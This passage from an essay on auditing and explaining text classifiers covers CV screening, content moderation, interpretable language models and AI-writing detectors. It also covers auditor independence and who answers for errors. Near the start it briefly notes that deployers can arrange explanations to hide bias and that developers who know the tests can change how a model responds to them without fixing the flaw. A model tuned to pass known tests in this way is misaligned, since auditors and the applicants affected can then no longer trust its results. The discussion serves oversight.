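A deployer can arrange explanations to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. An auditor's best protection is to control as much of the examination as possible.

An auditor should choose the cases herself. Suppose a classifier wrongly rejected 20 people out of 2,000. If the employer picks 100 files for her, she may see none of the 20. If she draws 100 at random from the complete log, she has a 64% chance of getting at least one, and with 300 she has a 96% chance. She still has to recognise the fault, and to check that the log is complete, for instance by comparing the number of rejections in it with the number of rejection emails the employer sent.

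Before she sees any results, she should also write down how she will analyse the cases. Otherwise she could try several methods and report the one that pleases her client or makes the best headline. The deployer shouldn't see the test texts in advance. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can change how a model responds to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

An auditor can use the deployer's log to check that she is testing the right system. She can resubmit a random sample of real applications and compare the scores with those in the log. If a letter scored 0.40 in March and the copy of the system she was given returns 0.55, she needs to find out why before testing anything else. With a prompted language model, she would have to repeat each run, because some variation is normal. The check assumes that nobody has edited the log, so it would help if the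 deployer regularly gave a copy to someone else to keep.

An auditor's prior knowledge also affects what she can establish. If she has read that medical students who took a leave are more likely to go without a place, she will think to test whether the way an application describes a leave affects the classifier's output. She could also bring applications that experienced recruiters have already judged, and compare the classifier's output with judgments that the deployer did not supply.

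Queries alone cannot distinguish two systems that give the same answers to everything an auditor asks, even if they treat other applicants differently. Suppose she tests 200 pairs of applications that differ only in a particular wording, and both applications in every pair get the same result. She can then say with 95% confidence that the wording changes the result for fewer than about 1.5% of similar applications. Among 2,000 such applicants, that could still be almost 30 people. This estimate assumes that her test applications resemble the real ones and that the system treats both the same way. She can therefore defend an upper limit on how often the wording matters, but not a claim that the classifier is free of bias.

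### The auditor's own conduct

Auditors can have opposed interests too, since they usually want to be hired again. In April 2026, Thalamus (2026) announced a partnership with Trustible, a company that sells software for managing AI risks. They plan to produce an inventory of Thalamus' AI systems, structured bias assessments, and audit-ready documents. Better records would make a later audit easier, but the partnership isn't a substitute for one, because Thalamus chose its partner and both companies have an interest in the arrangement looking successful.

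Financial auditors face the same difficulty, because the companies they examine pay them. Casper and colleagues write that in the United States, auditors of public companies must register with an oversight board, follow common standards and obey legal rules on conflicts of interest. In early 2024 they found no widely adopted norms of this kind for AI audits. Until such rules exist, a deployer that wants people to believe its audit could let a regulator or an applicants' organisation choose the auditor. It could also pay the whole fee before the results are known, and hire someone else to fix any problems the auditor finds.

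Deployers often resist giving auditors more access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's own servers, through an interface that doesn't allow them to copy the model. An auditor could also work at the developer's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. The risk of leaks is a good reason for an auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement that protects the model's weights, but not one that lets the client suppress her findings.

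An auditor who publishes her findings should also explain how she reached them. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had and what methods she used. A useful report would therefore give the version of the system, the number of queries, the tests that found nothing and any requests that the deployer refused.

The contract should also settle who informs the people affected. Thalamus did not email every applicant about the errors in its extracted grades because it wanted to avoid unnecessary panic, and it later apologised to those who would have wanted it to tell more people. An auditor who discovers that 20 people lost interviews through a fault will hear similar reasoning from her client. She is in a much stronger position if they agreed in advance to tell those people within, say, a month.

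The texts an auditor reads should also be protected. Application letters mention illnesses, divorces and dying parents, so they can reveal private information about relatives who never applied. Deleting names offers little protection because other details can still identify people. For example, a letter from an Ivy League medical student with ankylosing spondylitis and three leaves of absence identifies him to anyone who knows him.

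Synthetic applications don't expose anyone, which is one advantage of Markey's method, but they may not resemble real ones closely enough to reveal a rare fault. A reasonable compromise is to develop the tests on synthetic letters, then run them on real letters inside the deployer's systems and take away only the scores. The auditor also shouldn't paste real letters into an outside chatbot to help sort them. The AAMC similarly advises people who write references not to enter identifiable information about applicants into AI tools before confirming that the tools meet their institution's rules.

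## When is it right to rely on explanation tools in high-stakes decisions?

An employer needs explanation software only if it can't read its classifier directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should avoid that situation when much is at stake, by using models that people can understand without a second tool. Her argument has roughly five premises:

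1. A mistaken high-stakes decision can do serious harm, so people must be able to find a model's faults.
2. An explanation of an opaque model is sometimes wrong about it, and nobody can tell when.
3. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe it.
4. For most high-stakes decisions, someone can build a readable model that is as accurate as an opaque one.
5. Building it costs less than using a flawed model.

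*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that machine learning developed around tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where one mistake matters little. COMPAS, a risk score used by courts, has more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

Rudin supports the second premise by arguing that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. This is a good objection to methods like LIME, which fit a second model to the first. But an employer can also change the text, rerun the classifier and report the result: "With neutral wording in place of both phrases, your CV would have scored 0.70." That statement is true, and the classifier is still needed. Rudin objects that the smallest change needed for a different result varies between people, and that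 such statements don't help anyone weigh facts the model never saw. These limits are real and make the statement incomplete, but it is still true.

### Readable models of text

Suppose the employer replaces its network with a list of word weights, in which "women's" has −0.9 and "captured" has +0.5. Anyone who looks up "women's" finds the fault, and a developer can set that weight to zero, which is a large advantage over a network. But readers wouldn't learn from the list that "captured" has a positive weight because men use it more often. A perfectly faithful explanation could therefore still give a bad reason for a decision. The list might also contain 20,000 words, and Rudin herself notes that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

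The fourth premise is the weakest for text. Rudin's evidence mainly concerns structured data, which comes in tables whose columns already have a meaning. In Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. A cover letter has no such columns, and a model that ignores word order may lose accuracy because it can't distinguish "no forklift licence" from "forklift licence".

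An employer could extract facts from applicants' letters into columns and then apply a short points system. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used a language model in this way for research, turning applications for an American master's programme into 216 measures, such as length of public service. The extraction would sometimes be wrong, but an applicant could check "forklift licence: none" against her own letter, which she can't do with a score of 0.40. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text trouble tickets. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the team gained more by reading its models and correcting the data. Extracting facts first seems the best way to apply Rudin's argument to text, at least for jobs whose requirements someone can list.

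Rudin says that the extra analysts' time needed to build a readable model costs less than a flawed model would. But the supplier pays for that time, and applicants suffer from the flaws. She therefore considers a law against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are. This weaker rule suits text well, because a developer can train a word-weight model in an afternoon. If that model decided 86% of 2,000 applications correctly and a neural network 88%, the employer would have to argue that 40 more correct decisions justify using a model nobody can read.

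### A language model with concepts built in

In August 2026 Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, published evidence that a language model could be partly readable by design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, which passes its internal numbers through a layer of concepts before it chooses a token. About 33,700 of the concepts have labels that the company fixed in advance. They cover topics, such as state elections, and features of style, such as sarcasm. The model also learns concepts that had no label in training. The score of each possible output token $y$ is then an exact sum:

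$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for. If the model answered "unsuitable", an employer could see how much each concept contributed to that word. The employer could also weaken a concept without retraining the model.

This goes some way towards what Rudin wants, because the sum is part of the model's own computation. But Guide Labs doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model, and the sum doesn't show why a concept became active when the model read a letter. A label can also be incomplete. In the company's own example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. If that concept counted against an applicant, the number she was given would be correct, but the label would mislead her about the reason.

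After the model's final training, concepts accounted for 89% of the size of its output scores, but this includes the concepts without labels. Guide Labs showed people the words most closely associated with 100 of the labelled concepts. In 55% of responses they recognised a concept, and in 17% they found only noise.

Making the model readable reduced performance modestly in smaller experiments, and the reduction stayed roughly constant as the company increased computing power a thousandfold. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven general tests, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 for six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The version trained to follow instructions, the kind an employer would prompt, averaged 33.6 on six tests, while five comparable models averaged 45.4. These are the developer's own results on general knowledge and reasoning, so they give an employer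 little reason to trust the model with job applications yet.

### Six conditions

Most organisations will keep using opaque classifiers for now. It seems defensible to rely on explanations of them in high-stakes decisions if:

1. the tool answers a question that its audience has;
2. someone has tested it on this classifier and this kind of text;
3. its limits appear where people read the explanation;
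4. an appeal can change the outcome;
5. a named party answers for errors; and
6. the deployer has said when it will withdraw the classifier.

An explanation should answer a question its audience has, and developers, recruiters and applicants ask different questions. An employer can write down what each display is for and ask a few applicants whether they could use it, even if it can't buy a tool for each group and people often don't know their question until they see an explanation. Some applicants will find the display easier to use than others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* uses "epistemic fairness" for the equal ability of different groups to understand and act on explanations, and reports that no existing metric measures it.

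Small deployers will find testing the hardest condition to meet, since a school has no data scientists and its supplier may update the classifier before any test is finished. But the supplier can run the main test once for all its customers, and each customer can test a sample of its own texts after an update. A deployer that can't do even that doesn't know whether its explanations are true, so it shouldn't send them to anyone.

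Stating an explanation tool's limits takes little effort, which is also a weakness, because a supplier can print "may be inaccurate" under every highlight and later blame whoever relied on one. A better notice would give a test result, such as "Replacing the highlighted words changed the result for 62 of 100 rejected letters." But a busy recruiter will probably stop noticing even that within a week, so a notice can't make up for a missing test.

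Appeals let an applicant supply facts that the employer lacks. They mostly help people with the time and confidence to complain, so the deployer has good reason to check a random sample of unappealed decisions as well as hearing appeals.

**Someone should answer for errors.** Rudin observes that a mistake in a risk score can keep a prisoner in jail for years without affecting the company that built the score. The company then has little incentive to be careful. Naming a responsible person could also go wrong, if that person is a junior recruiter who takes the blame for software he didn't choose. The named party should be able to stop the use of the classifier and to pay for remedying its errors.

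It is easier to agree on when to withdraw a classifier before the organisation has spent money on it and got used to it. Suppose an employer has people re-examine 200 random rejections each month and suspends the classifier if at least six were wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, this will happen by chance in about 2% of months, and if the rate is 5%, it will happen in about 94%. The recruiters who take over may be worse than the classifier, so the employer should re-examine a sample of their rejections too, and suspension should lead to an investigation instead of automatically ending the classifier's use. This threshold would miss a fault that affects only a few people very badly, so a single proven case of discrimination should also be enough to suspend the classifier.

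### What explaining costs

Employers fear that applicants who learn what the classifier rewards will adapt their wording. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed, since improving a credit score should mean becoming a better borrower. Her reply works for a forklift licence, which an applicant can get once she learns that she needs it, but not for the word "captured", which makes nobody better at the job. The fault there lies in a classifier that rewards a word, and secrecy would favour applicants who can pay a coach to work it out. People also adapt without any explanation. In 2025, 56% of applicants to the programme that Isley and colleagues studied submitted at least one essay probably written mostly by a language model, although the programme forbade it.

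The risk of gaming doesn't usually justify withholding the reasons from a job applicant. It can justify telling a spammer less, because someone who learns which phrase blocked his message will misspell it next time. The platform can tell him which rule he broke without revealing the phrase.

Explanations can also expose private text. If a classifier scores an applicant partly on a confidential reference, highlighting the passages that affected her score would show her what her former manager wrote. A tool that explains an output by retrieving similar training texts, as Steerling-8B's does, could show her another applicant's letter. The employer should withhold these texts, but it can still tell her that the reference lowered her score.

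Trade secrets are the weakest of the three grounds. Telling an applicant what would have changed her result reveals very little about the formula. A competitor who collected thousands of such answers might be able to copy the classifier, so an employer may reasonably refuse to answer questions about letters the applicant didn't send. The employer may also keep the full list of weights secret. But secrecy can even create the opacity that explanation tools are supposed to remedy. According to Rudin, COMPAS's documentation suggests that people could understand the model if its owner published it.

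None of these reasons justifies withholding an explanation from an auditor. She isn't a job applicant or spammer who might game the classifier, and a confidentiality agreement can protect what she sees. If a company could keep auditors out as well, nobody outside it could tell whether it was protecting a valuable secret or hiding a fault.

### CV screening and content moderation

An employer can meet most of the conditions if it checks highlights by replacing the marked phrases and rerunning the classifier. Doing this for 1,950 rejected letters would take too long, but the employer can do it for everyone who asks. Timing the appeals is harder. If the employer fills every interview slot on Friday and hears appeals on Monday, an applicant who wins an appeal can no longer get an interview. It should keep a few slots open until the appeals are over. If it can't do that, it shouldn't let the classifier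 reject anyone without a recruiter reading the letter.

A highlight in a long post can help a content moderator even if it is only a rough guide, because he often needs to know where to look. The person who wrote the post needs to know which rule it broke, and a highlight doesn't show that. Speed matters more here than in hiring, because an appeal may restore a post too late to help. When a delay would do that kind of damage, as with a post announcing a demonstration, the classifier should send the post to a moderator and leave it up in the meantime, unless it threatens someone. The platform can delete obvious spam first and hear appeals later.

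Withdrawing a classifier is also different for a platform. An employer that switches off its classifier can read the letters, even if it takes weeks, but a large platform that did so might expose its users to much more abuse. The platform should set a withdrawal point for each rule and language separately. A test on English posts doesn't show how well the classifier or its highlights work in Welsh, and the platform can suspend automatic deletion in Welsh while leaving the rest of the system running.

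### AI-writing detectors in misconduct cases

Some AI-writing detectors score an essay and also highlight the passages that look most machine-written. How often detectors misclassify human writing as AI-written depends heavily on the product and its settings.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Isley and colleagues, who ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on admissions essays from the three years before ChatGPT. It flagged virtually none, and they found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or people who took English tests. GPTZero gave them free access, but their main results were similar with another detector, Pangram. They counted an essay as flagged only if GPTZero labelled it "AI written" with high confidence, so a university that also acts on "mixed" labels or lower confidence can't assume the same error rate.

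Publicly available detectors vary widely. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing company. The table shows the share of documents from 2018 to 2022 that each of five detectors wrongly flagged, before and after a human editor improved the English.

| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
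| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The same editing made one detector less likely to flag text and another more likely. Park and colleagues used a single threshold for all 13 detectors, and other thresholds would give different rates. They didn't test commercial products. One author works for the editing company. The study had no native writers for comparison, so its figures don't show whether the detectors are biased.

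Earlier tests did show bias. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes detectors that mislabelled more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers as AI-generated, but hardly ever did so with essays by American eighth-graders. When ChatGPT improved the non-native writers' vocabulary, the detectors flagged far fewer of their essays, so an honest student could have avoided a false accusation by using AI. The GPTZero results suggest that at least one company has largely fixed this for graduate applications, but they don't show whether other detectors have improved.

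Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, found a smaller difference. A detector flagged 1.9% of posts from Reddit forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. The detector dates from 2019, so this is weak evidence about current products. Chambers and Kelley also describe disputes over accusations. An autistic professor was accused of using AI to write emails, and an autistic student who denied an accusation pointed out that her writing is formulaic. In a 2023 survey, 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for an assignment, and the share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino ones. These accounts come from the people accused, and some may be untrue.

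Even a low error rate adds up. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, a student who writes 40 essays during her degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, because a detector that reacts to formulaic prose will react again to a student who writes that way. In that case, a second flag confirms the first much less than it seems to.

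The highlighted passages are worse evidence than the score. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that detectors do poorly on short segments, on texts that often switch between human and machine sentences, and on AI sentences that people have edited. A highlighted sentence is a short segment, so an error rate measured on whole essays doesn't apply to it. Chambers and Kelley add that a plagiarism checker can produce the copied source, but an AI detector has nothing comparable to check.

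Even faithful highlights don't show a misconduct panel who wrote the sentences. The tool therefore fails the first condition, and panels shouldn't treat its highlights as evidence.

A defender of detectors could reply that a panel without one would rely on instinct, which may be worse. Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to judge which essays AI had written. Given one essay that GPTZero labelled AI-written and one it labelled human, staff would find the first more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reply is fair for scores, since a high-confidence score from a well-tested detector is a reasonable ground for asking to see a student's drafts. But the score shouldn't decide the case, and whoever marks the essay shouldn't see the score. The same staff gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' measured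 quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged them.

Universities can also easily set a rule for when to stop using an AI-writing detector. Each year they could run the current version on several thousand essays that students handed in before ChatGPT existed, and drop it if it flags more than, say, one in a thousand.

### Who answers for what

At least four parties can contribute to a false explanation, and each controls something different.

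| Party | What it should answer for |
|---|---|
| Tool maker, who writes the explanation software | Saying accurately what the scores mean and when they are known to fail |
| Vendor, who sells the classifier and its explanations | Testing the two together, keeping old versions, and telling customers about updates and faults |
| Deployer | Choosing the product and the cut-off, testing it on its own texts, hearing appeals and correcting decisions |
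| Reviewer | Reading the text itself, and overruling the output when there is good reason to |

If each party answered only for its own part, an applicant with a complaint could spend months going from one to the next. The deployer should therefore answer to her for the whole decision and recover its costs from the vendor if the vendor was at fault. The deployer chose the vendor and could have asked for test results before signing, while the applicant had no say in the choice and may not even know the vendor's name. These reasons apply even to a small company that believed a false sales pitch, though the rule may seem hard on it.

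A volunteer who publishes free software with an honest manual hasn't wronged the applicant if a vendor ignores the manual. The case is different if the maker advertises the tool as showing why a model made its decision, because vendors will repeat that claim to people who can't check it.

A reviewer's responsibility for a decision depends on what the deployer lets him do. If he has thirty seconds per letter and his manager treats every overruling of the classifier as a mistake, the manager bears most of the responsibility. But the reviewer bears a good part of it if he has ten minutes, sees that "team of twelve" is a strange reason to reject someone for this job, and approves the rejection anyway.
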